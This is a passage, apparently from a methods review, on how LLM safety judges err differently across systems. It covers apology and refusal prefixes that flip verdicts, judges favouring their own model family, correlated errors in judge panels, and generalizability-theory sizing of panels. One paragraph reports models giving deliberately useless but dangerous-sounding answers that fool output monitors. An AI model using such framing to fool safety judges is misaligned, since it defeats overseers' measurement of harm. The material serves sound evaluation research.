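A system that changed only by adopting a narrative tone would appear 16 points safer under the HarmBench classifier and 4 points less safe under Llama Guard 3. These figures are rough, because the 24-point rise in the HarmBench classifier's misses is only 12 of 50 harmful responses. Storytelling is also a bigger change in style than most safety training would cause. Bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy, so a change in style doesn't always increase errors.

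Apologies are closer to what safety training produces. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested eleven judges from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families, mostly models from 2024. In one test, each judge compared two copies of the same response and chose the safer one or declared a tie. One copy began with an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond, followed by the full response. The apologetic copy's net win rate (wins minus losses, as a share of all comparisons) reached 98% with GPT-4 Turbo. It was −49% with Command R, which favored the copy without the apology, and the apology had little effect on Command R Plus.

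The 98% figure overstates the danger to a normal comparison, where the two responses also differ in content. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested that case by adding the apology to every response from one of two competing models. The largest increase in that model's safety win rate was 15 points, again with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and an increase of that size is still more than enough to decide many published comparisons. The win rate fell by 8 points with Command R and changed by only 1 point with two other judges.

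A judge's agreement with human labels did not reliably predict whether it would resist these effects. If most safe responses in a validation set contain an apology, a judge that has only learned to detect apologies will agree with the human labels very often.

Some newer judges are much harder to mislead. In *Style Over Substance* (2026), Zhou, Ye and colleagues added fixed sentences before or after 600 saved responses and compared each judge's verdicts with and without the addition. A brief refusal before a harmful response flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts to "safe", but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. No addition flipped more than 1.2% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts, which is within the rate at which its verdicts change on reruns. Llama Guard 4 was vulnerable to a different addition, a sentence presenting the response as material for a university course, which flipped 12.3%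 of its correct verdicts.

The grading prompt also mattered. When Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini's prompt with a shorter one that included an instruction to ignore tone and framing, the brief refusal flipped only 1.7% of verdicts. The original prompt already included a warning that a refusal followed by operational detail is unsafe, so a warning in the rubric is weak evidence that the judge can apply it.

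Their breakdown by target system is the most relevant result for comparing systems, because it shows that the same habit can lead to different judge errors for different systems. With the original prompt, the same brief refusal flipped 39% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on Vicuna's harmful responses, 26% on Llama 2's and 8% on GPT-4's. Suppose two systems both have a true rate of 20%, which a judge with the error rates in the first row of the constructed examples would measure as 22%. If both systems began every harmful response with this refusal, a 39% flip rate would lower one system's measured rate to about 15%, while an 8% flip rate would lower the other's to about 21%.

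These are worst cases, since no real system opens every harmful response with a refusal. Additions that only changed the tone, such as a disclaimer or a moralising remark, flipped about 2% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on average. To check whether the problem affects their own comparison, researchers could count how often each system produces the pattern that misleads their judge.

Safety training can also make a judge produce more false positives, which makes a safer system look worse. A model that explains why a request is dangerous gives the judge more alarming text to misread than one that refuses in a sentence. *Comparison requires valid measurement* cites an earlier jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often labelled Claude 2.1's particular style of safe response harmful, but rarely made that mistake with other models. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine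 AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* describes models that answer harmful requests with material that sounds dangerous but is subtly wrong or useless. These answers fooled every output-based monitor in its tests, and the tendency to give them varied unpredictably even within a model family.

Whether a judge is wrong to flag a deliberately useless recipe as harmful depends on the policy. The human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if it showed an intent to comply, even if the instructions would not work. Under that policy, judges that flag the recipe are right. A study that compares a model that gives such answers with one that doesn't needs to choose its policy before anyone looks at the scores.

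### A reversal with known answers

People can disagree about the true labels in safety evaluations. Fiedler mostly avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic subjects. The judge received a model's reasoning without its final answer and classified whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The positive label is "correct" instead of "harmful", but the algebra is the same.

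On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B answered 76.6% correctly and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 71.8% correctly, a 4.8-point lead for Gemma. With Mistral Large as the judge, the measured accuracies were 69.9% for Gemma and 82.6% for Qwen, which put Gemma 12.7 points behind, mainly because the judge marked 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers as correct but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The 95% confidence interval for the measured gap ran from about 8 to 17 points in Qwen's favour, so an ordinary significance test would have found Qwen significantly better even though Gemma was more accurate.

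A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, made nearly the same mistake and put Gemma 3 behind by 11.5 points. Two judges from different developers can therefore share a differential error, and their agreement would have made the false result more convincing.

The setup may partly explain some of these errors. The judges had instructions to accept reasoning only if it was accurate and sufficient, while the reference label depended only on the final answer. If Gemma more often reached the right answer through poor or incomplete reasoning, it was reasonable for the judges to reject those responses. But the scores would still have misled a reader who took them as measures of accuracy.

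On the law questions, Mistral Large's verdicts put the two models' accuracies at about 72% and 70% when they were really 33% and 31%, yet the measured difference was 2.5 points and the true one was 2.6. This was luck, because a judge that poor at telling right answers from wrong ones would have shrunk the difference to less than half a point if its error rates had been the same for both models. Its unequal error rates happened to restore the difference. A correct difference therefore doesn't prove that the judge is sound, and researchers who check a judge on one pair of systems can't assume that it will work on the next.

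### Why one overall accuracy figure is not enough

Papers often justify a judge with a single figure, such as its accuracy on a mixed sample of responses. If a comparison uses equally many responses from two systems, the error in the measured difference can be at most twice the judge's overall error rate on those responses. The error reaches this limit when every mistake favours the same system. A judge that is 95% accurate on those responses could therefore misstate the difference by up to 10 points. The actual error will usually be much smaller, but the 95% figure doesn't guarantee that, and many claimed improvements are smaller than 10 points.

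Crayton's case study examines the same problem in a comparison of different prompts to the same models. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists. Follow-up prompts then asked the models to reconsider or pressured them in various ways, and an automatic scorer labelled each response by whether it made an unsupported claim about the invented subject.

On a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer had an F1 of 0.916, which is good by the usual standards. F1 combines the true-positive rate with precision, the share of flagged responses that deserve the flag, and has a maximum of 1. But the scorer's false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38 responses) under one prompt to 33.3% (7 of 21) under another. These counts are small, and the differences in the rate across all six prompts were not statistically significant (p = 0.105).

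The stronger evidence comes from a second sample, in which Crayton compared prompts on the same 300 pairs of models and questions. With the scorer's labels, telling a model that it surely knew the answer produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral request to reconsider. With labels from a separate reference rater, the difference was only 2.3 points, with an interval from −3.2 to 7.8, so there may be no effect. Two other comparisons kept their direction under the reference labels, though one shrank from 11.3 points to 7.0.

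Crayton's reference raters were also language models. A second one agreed on the 2.3-point figure, but without human labels we can't tell whether 2.3 is closer to the truth than 9.3. The study does show that a scorer with an excellent overall score can produce a headline effect four times as large as another careful rater's.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* has a small example with two target systems.

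The 2025 paper used Gemini 2.5 Flash as its main judge and GPT-4o as a check on 150 responses. Both judges rated 40.0% of Claude 4.5 Opus's responses safe. For Gemini 3 Pro, the Gemini judge rated 26.0% safe and GPT-4o rated 18.0% safe, so Claude's lead is 14 points with the Gemini judge and 22 with GPT-4o. The paper attributes the judges' disagreement to the Gemini judge favouring a related model. That is plausible, but GPT-4o could equally have been too strict with Gemini 3 Pro. Two human experts agreed with 86.7% of verdicts in a separate sample, but this pooled figure can't show which judge was wrong about which system.

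Checking the judge separately on each system could show whether its errors distort the comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each target system and attack method, and notes that jailbreak studies rarely do so. With enough human labels for each system's responses, researchers can also correct the measured rates. Labelling is expensive because detecting the differences that matter takes large samples. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point gap between false-positive rates of around 20% to 30% takes about 292 truly negative responses from each system.

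## Choosing judges that can check one another

Having a judge panel, a set of judges that all score the same responses, is a cheaper check than human labelling. The judges' agreement supports a result only if they would probably have disagreed had the result been wrong. Fiedler's two judges came from different developers but made the same mistake, so their agreement was very weak evidence. Researchers cannot guarantee that judges' errors are independent, but they can rule out some known reasons for judges to favour the same system.

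### Judges that took part in training

Some judges help train the system they later score, by supplying the reward or choosing the training examples. Training then pushes the system towards responses the judge scores highly, including harmful ones it wrongly labels safe. The judge may miss more harmful responses after training than before, which is differential error. A held-out judge, one not used in training, can also be wrong, but the training did not target its particular weaknesses.

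*ShallowDefend* trains models to resist harmful requests spread over several turns of a conversation, and compares two kinds of reward. The model assesses the user's intent, commits to complying or refusing, and then replies. The self-verified reward uses a simple rule to check that the model chose to refuse in conversations known to be harmful and to comply in benign ones. The external reward comes from the HarmBench classifier, which labels the final reply. Five judges besides the study's main one scored models trained with each reward and with several earlier methods on five safety benchmarks, giving 25 combinations of judge and benchmark for each base model.

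On Qwen3-8B, the self-verified variant ranks first or second in all 25 combinations and first outright in 22. According to the paper's text, the external-reward variant drops out of the top two in 9. The published scores show 7 such cases, or 8 if untrained models using the same system prompts count as competitors. Five of the 7 are on one benchmark of human-written attacks, where the variant ranks third or fourth under every judge. Because all five judges detect this weakness, it reveals little about how much the results depend on the judge. The other two are on AdvBench and HarmBench, where only Qwen3Guard ranks the variant below second.

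The paper describes all five judges as held out, but one of them is the HarmBench classifier that supplied the external reward. This overlap doesn't seem to have inflated the external-reward variant's scores much. On Qwen3-8B, averaged over the five benchmarks, that variant trails the self-verified one by 2.5 points under the HarmBench classifier and by 1.7 to 7.9 points under the other four judges. On Llama 3.1 8B, the external-reward variant has the higher average under all five judges. The self-verified variant's lead on Qwen3-8B is therefore well supported, but it doesn't follow that rule-based rewards generally hold up better across judges.

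Filtering training data creates a similar problem. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite their own answers to sensitive requests, then trained them on the rewrites that Gemma 4 rated more helpful than the originals. Gemma 4 was also the main judge of the trained models, so the team repeated the comparison on four models with two judges that had no part in the filtering or training, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.

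The new judges agreed with Gemma 4 on 94.8% to 99.7% of harmlessness comparisons and 74.0% to 91.8% of helpfulness comparisons. Nearly all the harmlessness verdicts were ties, which inflates raw agreement. When Gemma 4 compared the original answers with the rewrites, before any fine-tuning, it rated at least 97.5% of the harmlessness comparisons as ties for the same four models.

The helpfulness figures are more informative because those verdicts varied. Manoranjan and colleagues inspected the disagreements and attribute them mainly to the new judges calling fewer ties, with little dispute about which answer was better. But readers can't work out from an agreement rate what win rate each new judge would have produced. GPT-5.6 Luna is also distantly connected to the training, because GPT-5.4 wrote some of the guidelines behind the rewrites. This connection is much weaker than supplying a reward,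 but a paper should disclose it.

### Judges from a target's own family

Judges often favour systems from their own model family, such as the Qwen or Llama series. This bias is easy to mismeasure, since a Qwen judge may also prefer Qwen's answers because they are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separated bias from answer quality by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Judges from four open model families compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, and no judge scored its own output.

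With ties counted as half a win, Qwen's answers won 62.0% of their comparisons under the Qwen judge and 54.4% under the other three judges, a lift of 7.6 points. Yi's answers were much weaker, winning 49.7% under the Yi judge and 42.1% under the others, but the lift was the same. All four families showed a lift, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Comparing the win rate each judge gave its own family with the win rate it gave the other families would have put Qwen's bias at 16 points and Yi's at about zero.

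Judges can favour answers from their own model family even when the answers are unlabelled. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked unlabelled answers to medical questions and placed their own family's answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Each judge's family included the judge itself, so some of this gap may reflect a preference for its own writing. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could predict the wording of their own family's answers more easily, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%. Familiar wording may therefore explain much of the preference, though their analysis can't establish the cause.

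Judges don't always favor models from their own family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign that judges gave those models lower failure rates. But researchers can't know in advance whether a judge will favor its own family, so they should leave out any judge that shares a family with a target system, or flag its scores.

In pairwise judging, the choice of judges also depends on which model wrote the reference answers. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which measures personality traits in models, compared every model with GPT-4o. It left out GPT judges for one of its tests because they would have come from the same model family as one side of every comparison.

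A judge from the same model family as a target is a bigger problem when the targets come from different developers than when they are two versions of one model. In a before-and-after comparison, the judge's preference for its family's writing should raise both versions' scores and largely cancel out, unless training makes the writing less familiar to the judge. Qwen3Guard is therefore a reasonable judge for comparing training methods on Qwen3-8B. The bias doesn't cancel in the same way for a judge that supplied the training reward, because that judge influenced only the version trained on its reward.

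### Every judge scores every response

In a crossed design, every judge scores every response with the same rubric. Researchers can then separate how well each system scores on average, how strict each judge is on average, and whether particular judges favour particular systems. Variation from the last of these is called system-by-judge variance. If one judge scores systems A and B while another scores C and D, a gap between A and C could come from the systems or the judges. If the judges also use different prompts, as in Zhang's supplement, readers can't tell the effect of the judge model from the effect of the prompt wording.

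In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) used a crossed design to study psychological safety. GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models each wrote 1,000 messages in simulated mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations. A judge from each family then scored all 3,000 messages from 0 to 5, using one fixed prompt. The Gemini judge gave Gemini's messages an average of 4.14, while the other two judges gave them 3.16. The paper reports this as an own-family premium of 0.99 points.

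That premium includes Gemini's leniency towards everyone. Its average over all the messages was 4.56, compared with 4.05 for the GPT-5 judge and 3.67 for the Claude judge. Since each family wrote a third of the messages, these averages also imply how each judge treated the other families:

| Judge | Own family's messages, relative to the other judges | Other families' messages, relative to the other judges | Difference |
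|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +0.99 | +0.56 | +0.43 |
| GPT-5 | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Claude | −0.12 | −0.89 | +0.77 |

More than half of Gemini's premium is ordinary leniency. The Claude judge was relatively generous to its own family because it scored the others much more harshly, although Keeman and Keeman describe its −0.12 as mild self-criticism. The last column also reflects more than favouritism. Scores near the top of the scale leave little room for strict and lenient judges to differ, and Claude's figure may be high partly because all three judges gave its messages high scores.

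Awuni and colleagues did not need this second correction because they used pairwise judging, in which a judge has to pick one answer over the other and can't rate both leniently. With pointwise scores, researchers need to allow for each judge's strictness as well as each system's quality.

When a judge is flagged for possibly favoring its own family, it is safer to keep all the scores and publish the comparison twice, once with that judge and once without it for every system. Dropping each judge's scores for its own family and averaging the rest breaks the crossed design, because different judges then score different systems. The GPT-5 and Claude judges, whose overall averages have a mean of 3.86, would score Gemini's messages, while the GPT-5 and Gemini judges, with a mean of about 4.31, would score Claude's. Claude would gain roughly 0.45 points over Gemini from having more lenient judges.

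### Different developers and different kinds of judge

Judges from one developer often share training data and habits, so a second judge from the same family is a weak check on the first. *SynthAVE* (2026), which checked labels for online shopping data with a panel of 21 judge configurations, found an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), one model audited a Qwen judge's verdicts on questions with misleading cues. A Qwen auditor raised accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0% when the cue was a false appeal to authority, but an auditor from another family did better on three of the four kinds of cue.

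A safety panel should also include general models and safety classifiers. In MultiBreak, for example, a panel of only Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard would have missed the near-inversion. GPT-4o-mini was a less accurate judge but still useful, because its disagreement showed that the ranking needed checking.

Mixing general models and classifiers makes it harder to use one rubric, because a general model can follow whatever rubric the researcher supplies, while many classifiers come with their own template and harm categories. Researchers can give all the general models the same rubric and treat each classifier as a separate judge configuration. They should then not attribute a classifier's disagreement with the general models to the model alone, since the rubrics may also differ.

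### Why five votes from one judge barely help

Running one judge several times and taking the majority verdict is easier than finding more judges. This works well if the judge's mistakes are random and independent across runs. But if the judge misinterprets a response, it will probably do so again.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, model this with a beta-binomial distribution. Let *p* be the accuracy of a single vote and *ρ* the correlation between the errors of two votes on the same item. Each item has its own probability *q* that a vote on it is correct, and *q* follows a beta distribution with parameters

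α = *ps* and β = (1 − *p*)*s*, where *s* = 1/*ρ* − 1.

For a given *q*, the votes are independent. The chance that most of *K* votes are correct, for an odd *K*, is then

P(majority correct) = Σ C(*K*, *k*) × B(α + *k*, β + *K* − *k*) / B(α, β),

where the sum runs over every *k* greater than *K*/2, C(*K*, *k*) counts the ways to choose which *k* votes are correct, and B is the beta function. When *ρ* is close to 0, *q* is about the same for every item and the votes behave like separate opinions. When *ρ* is close to 1, *q* is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the judge gets an item right every time or wrong every time.

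Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time. A majority of five votes would be right 94.2% of the time if the errors were independent, but 80.7% of the time if they had a correlation of 0.7. With a correlation of 0.95, the four extra votes would add less than 0.1 percentage points.

Yang, Hou and Yang measured correlations about this high. They ran juries of repeated votes from one judge on LLMBar, 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. The error correlation was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax judges. The median error in predicted jury accuracy was 7.8 points assuming independence and 0.8 points with the beta-binomial model. Some of that fit is expected, since they estimated the correlations from the same votes.

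Their most detailed example is a little misleading because it makes voting look slightly beneficial. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, but the rise of 1.9 points amounts to about eight of the 419 pairs and is probably noise. Because the judge was wrong more often than right, five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%, so the example does show that the votes were far from independent.

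Repeated runs of one judge are useful for measuring how much its verdicts vary by chance. But a paper should not present five matching verdicts from that judge as agreement among five judges.

### What mixed panels gain and what they miss

Judges from different families make more varied mistakes than one judge repeated, and they can expose a preference that only one family has. In Yang, Hou and Yang's study, though, juries of different models also did worse than independent errors would predict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses this loss as a number of effective votes:

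effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli gave nine judges from seven families a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels per item. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of the human labels 90.9% of the time. That is good, but independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

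More capable judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels of judges on RewardBench, which tests general judging, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers safety preferences. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average error correlation of 0.56 on RewardBench and 0.60 on PKU-SafeRLHF. On PKU-SafeRLHF, their majority verdict was right 68.0% of the time, below the three judges' individual average of 71%.

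Mistakes in the reference labels may account for some of this correlation. These judges disagreed with only 8% of the labels on RewardBench. If some of those labels were wrong, good judges would all appear to make errors on the same items.

Adding five smaller open-weight judges to a panel of six frontier models helped more than choosing frontier judges from different developers. On RewardBench, errors correlated at 0.42 between frontier judges from different developers and 0.40 between Gemini judges, but at only 0.07 between a frontier judge and an open-weight one. The mixed panel of eleven had 3.8 effective votes, twice as many as the six frontier judges alone. Its majority verdict was the most accurate of any panel on the safety pairs, at 71.3%. On RewardBench, however, its accuracy was 91.5%, below the 93.3% of the three-model panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. A weak judge's disagreement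 can therefore be useful even if its vote should not count equally.

The makeup of a mixed panel also affects its verdicts. Awuni and colleagues found that changing which model families were on the panel altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a balanced panel of all the families. Researchers who choose the panel after seeing the scores could therefore pick one that gives the result they want.

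Averaging also causes a problem when one judge is an outlier. In Keeman and Keeman's study, the Gemini judge marked 9.7% of replies in crisis conversations as failures, compared with 26.7% for the GPT-5 judge and 30.8% for the Claude judge. In one conversation, a user at risk of self-harm had the means at hand, and the reply did not direct them to further help. Gemini gave the reply full marks for crisis handling, and the panel's average was still above 3 out of 5. Keeman and Keeman have a stake in this criticism because they offer their own specialised judge as the alternative, but the published scores support it.

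*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) shows that adding judges doesn't remove this kind of bias from an average if the same share of them still err in the same direction. It recommends the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from all the judges' scores. When each judge gives a single score, this is the ordinary median. A median limits the influence of one outlying judge, but if most of the panel mistakes an apology for a refusal, the median will be wrong too.

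## How many judges a result needs

Extra judges and extra prompts both cost money, so researchers need to know which would do more to make a result dependable. They can calculate this with generalizability theory, which educational researchers developed to measure how much a mark depends on the examiner, the questions or the occasion. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies the theory to human and language-model markers of a Chinese exam. In AI evaluation, the target system corresponds to the pupil and the judge to the examiner.

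### Where the variation in scores comes from

In a crossed design, the theory splits each score into parts:

score = overall average + system + prompt + judge + system-by-prompt + system-by-judge + prompt-by-judge + residual

The researcher wants to know the system part. The prompt part is high for prompts that every system answers well, and the judge part is high for lenient judges. The "by" terms are interactions, which depend on a particular combination, as when a system is unusually good at one prompt or a judge favours one system. The residual is everything else, including any change when the same judge scores the same answer again.

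When two systems face the same prompts and judges, the prompt, judge and prompt-by-judge parts add the same amount to both averages and cancel. That leaves four variances: S for system, J for system-by-judge, P for system-by-prompt and R for the residual. With *k* judges and *n* prompts, the relative error variance, meaning the error that affects comparisons between systems, is

E = P/*n* + J/*k* + R/(*n* × *k*)

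Adding prompts shrinks the terms containing P and R, but shrinking the term containing J requires more judges. If a judge favours one system's style, scoring more answers with that judge will not remove the bias.

The reliability coefficient compares the variation between systems with this error:

reliability = S / (S + E)

A value of 1 would mean that new prompts and judges of the same kind would reproduce the scores' differences exactly, and researchers often aim for 0.8. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest gap between two systems' averages that would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level:

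minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2E)

The 2 accounts for error in both systems' averages. A study would detect a true difference of this size only about half the time, despite the name. For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference would have to be about 1.4 times as large.

### One judge and a thousand prompts

If the variances are 0.10 for systems, 0.05 for system-by-judge, 0.60 for system-by-prompt and 0.90 for the residual, then with one judge and 100 prompts the error variance is 0.05 + 0.006 + 0.009 = 0.065. Reliability is therefore 0.10 / 0.165 = 0.61. The same calculation gives the other rows.

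| Judges | Prompts | Verdicts per system | Reliability | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 33 | 99 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Using ten times as many prompts raises the single judge's reliability by only 0.05, because it is already close to its ceiling of S / (S + J), or 0.67. Three judges reading 33 answers each are more reliable than one judge could be with any number of prompts.

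The formula also gives a minimum panel size. To detect a difference *d*, a study needs more than 7.7 × J / *d*² judges, even with unlimited prompts. In this example, detecting a difference of 0.3 would require at least five judges.

Whether J counts as error depends on the claim. If the claim is only that one system scores higher than another under GPT-4.1-mini, J drops out and the minimum detectable difference with 100 prompts is 0.34. If the claim is that the system is better, J counts as error, because a reader using another judge should then be able to get the same result.

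Most published intervals leave J out, even though they are reported alongside the broader claim. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows how such intervals fail as a study grows. Intervals built from one judge and one judge prompt should have contained the average over three judges and five judge prompts 95% of the time. With 2,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two answers, they contained it 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed the intervals around the result for a single judge and prompt.

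The formula has two weaknesses that affect safety claims. It counts a bias that every judge shares as a difference between systems, so the bias is included in S and raises the reliability coefficient. Fiedler's two judges would have looked reliable even though both put the less accurate model well ahead. The formula also treats the two systems as unrelated, so it overstates the error when they are versions of the same model and a judge's preferences partly cancel out.

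### Ceilings on helpfulness benchmarks

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) estimated these variances from about 350,000 judgments. Nine judges each scored the answers three times, from 0 to 5, using one general rubric. The prompts came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and a set Anand built from the prompts on which systems' scores differed most. On the three public benchmarks, the judges scored 42 systems (fourteen models, each with three prompt configurations).

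Six of Anand's nine judges were current models from two developers, and Anand treats them as the main panel. Anand added the other three as tests: a deliberately weak model, an older model, and a duplicate of another judge, with the duplicate served by a different provider.

| Prompts | Single-judge ceiling, nine judges | Single-judge ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8, nine judges | Judges needed for 0.8, six current judges |
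|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 | 2 | 1 |
| Anand's selected prompts | 0.75 | 0.93 | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns assume 30 prompts and three runs per judge. MT-Bench's six-judge ceiling is 0.798 before rounding, so one judge can't reach 0.8.

The number of judges a benchmark needs depends on which judges a researcher would consider using. For MT-Bench, excluding three judges that few people would choose reduces the number needed from 25 to 5. The estimates are also imprecise (the 95% interval for MT-Bench's six-judge ceiling is 0.68 to 0.87), and they cover judges from only two developers.

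Improving the judge prompt can help as much as adding judges. When Anand replaced the general rubric with MT-Bench's template, ten-point scale and reference answers, the ceiling rose from 0.62 to 0.80 on matched data, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. But the minimum detectable difference fell only from 0.61 to 0.56 points, so most of the gain came from the new prompt spreading the systems' scores further apart.

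Reliability depends on how much the answers or systems being judged differ in quality. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) simulated a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.7% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. One reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. In Anand's data, systems accounted for 4.5% of the variance in MT-Bench scores across all 42 systems, but 2.8% across the configurations of ten frontier models.

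A coefficient from a wide mix of old and new systems is a poor guide to comparing two current ones. Neighbouring systems in Anand's top ten differed by about 0.01 points on average, and one judge put them in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time. Three judges did barely better. Some differences are too small for any affordable panel to detect reliably, so it is reasonable to report such systems as tied.

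### Published gains against the noise

The minimum detectable difference doesn't contain S, so it avoids the problem of spread and can be compared directly with a claimed improvement. With one judge and each benchmark's usual number of prompts, Anand's minimum detectable differences range from 0.41 to 1.24 points on the five-point scale. In an audit of published papers, Anand found 60 improvements that could be converted to that scale, with a median of 0.28 points.

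The pooled comparison is rough because most of the 60 gains came from benchmarks that Anand did not measure. Seventeen came from MT-Bench, and all of them were smaller than 0.54 points, the minimum detectable difference at its usual 80 prompts. Their median was 0.17 points.

These thresholds come from the nine-judge panel, which includes the weak and outdated models. If the spread between systems stayed the same, the six-judge ceiling would imply an MT-Bench threshold of roughly 0.39 points. The median gain would still be less than half of that, though a few of the seventeen might exceed it. A gain below the threshold may still be real, and many of these papers may have compared versions of one model, for which the threshold is probably too high. But a single judge's score isn't enough to rule out that judge's preferences as the explanation.

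### Asking which answer is better

Judges agreed much more when Anand asked them to choose between answers. Four judges compared 12 systems against GPT-4o mini on 24 prompts, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. The single-judge ceiling rose to 0.986, with an interval of 0.93 to 1.00. A single judge reached a reliability of 0.93, so one judge is enough by the usual standard.

The order of the answers had a large effect. On average, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and for one system the shift was 25 points. The median gain in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7.0 points, so a study that always puts the new system first could produce a gain that large from order alone. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the average advantage of coming first.

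One judge is enough to separate systems as different as these, whose win rates ranged from 10% to 87%, but not to detect a typical published gain. Even with balanced orders and AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the minimum detectable difference was 9.8 points with one judge. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the judge, since the published system-by-judge variance of 0.0011 implies a floor of 9.2 points even with unlimited prompts. Anand instead blames the small size of the effects and the limited number of prompts. A second judge lowers the minimum detectable difference to 7.1 points. These figures come from only four judges, but they suggest that pairwise studies of close systems need a panel too. Some of Ayyagari's judges disagreed about the order of 13 of 45 pairs of systems on Arena-Hard, which also supports using a panel.

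### What carries over to harm labels

All of Anand's benchmarks measure helpfulness. The same algebra applies to harm labels, so a single judge has a ceiling there too. But the size of J for helpfulness does not carry over, and there is little direct evidence of its size for harm.

Messing analysed labels from three judges on 141 responses to AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness made up 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular responses, and 12.4% from judges reacting differently to the wording of the judge prompt. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would roughly halve the standard error, at nine times the cost.

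This is good evidence that measuring a safety level needs several judges, but weaker evidence about comparisons, where a judge's overall strictness cancels out. J would be part of the 16.7%. Messing treats each response as a separate item, so the analysis can't distinguish a judge that dislikes one system from a judge that dislikes responses scattered across systems.

The same kind of analysis, applied to the 20 attack success rates in MultiBreak's table of five systems and four judges, gives a rough estimate of 13 points for the system-by-judge standard deviation. The estimated system variance is zero, because the systems' averages differ by less than the judges' disagreements alone would produce. Leaving out GPT-4o-mini, whose ranking disagreed with human labels, lowers the standard deviation to about 8.5 points but leaves the system variance at zero. With this lower standard deviation,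 one judge could separate two systems only if their rates differed by more than about 23 points.

Twenty numbers from an unusually bad case can't establish a typical value for J. On SpecBench, where four judges ranked twelve systems almost identically, J must be small compared with the differences between systems. Harm benchmarks evidently vary widely, so a team can't reuse J from another study, but it can estimate its own from a pilot in which several judges score the same small set of responses from several systems.

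### Rerunning one judge or rotating several

Running one judge repeatedly reduces only the run-to-run part of the residual, which is usually small. For *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini score 200 outputs ten times for each of several measures, then compared its scores with those of Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3. For faithfulness to a source text, the standard deviation was 0.043 within one judge and 0.100 between judges. For sensitivity to irrelevant material, it was 0.054 within one judge and 0.221 between judges.

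They describe the variance between judges as two to four times larger, but that is the ratio of standard deviations. The ratio of variances, which the formula above uses, is about 5 to 17. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a similar ratio of about 13. Both comparisons include differences in how strict the judges are, so they overstate how much a second judge helps in comparing systems. They are still strong evidence against using the budget for reruns. Anand's best designs for MT-Bench used one run at every budget tried. The best design for 120 verdicts per system had four judges and 30 prompts, and the best for 1,080 had ten judges and 108 prompts.

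Rerunning judges to measure noise can also give misleading results. Anand's provider at first answered 99.8% of repeated requests with a stored copy of the earlier response, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

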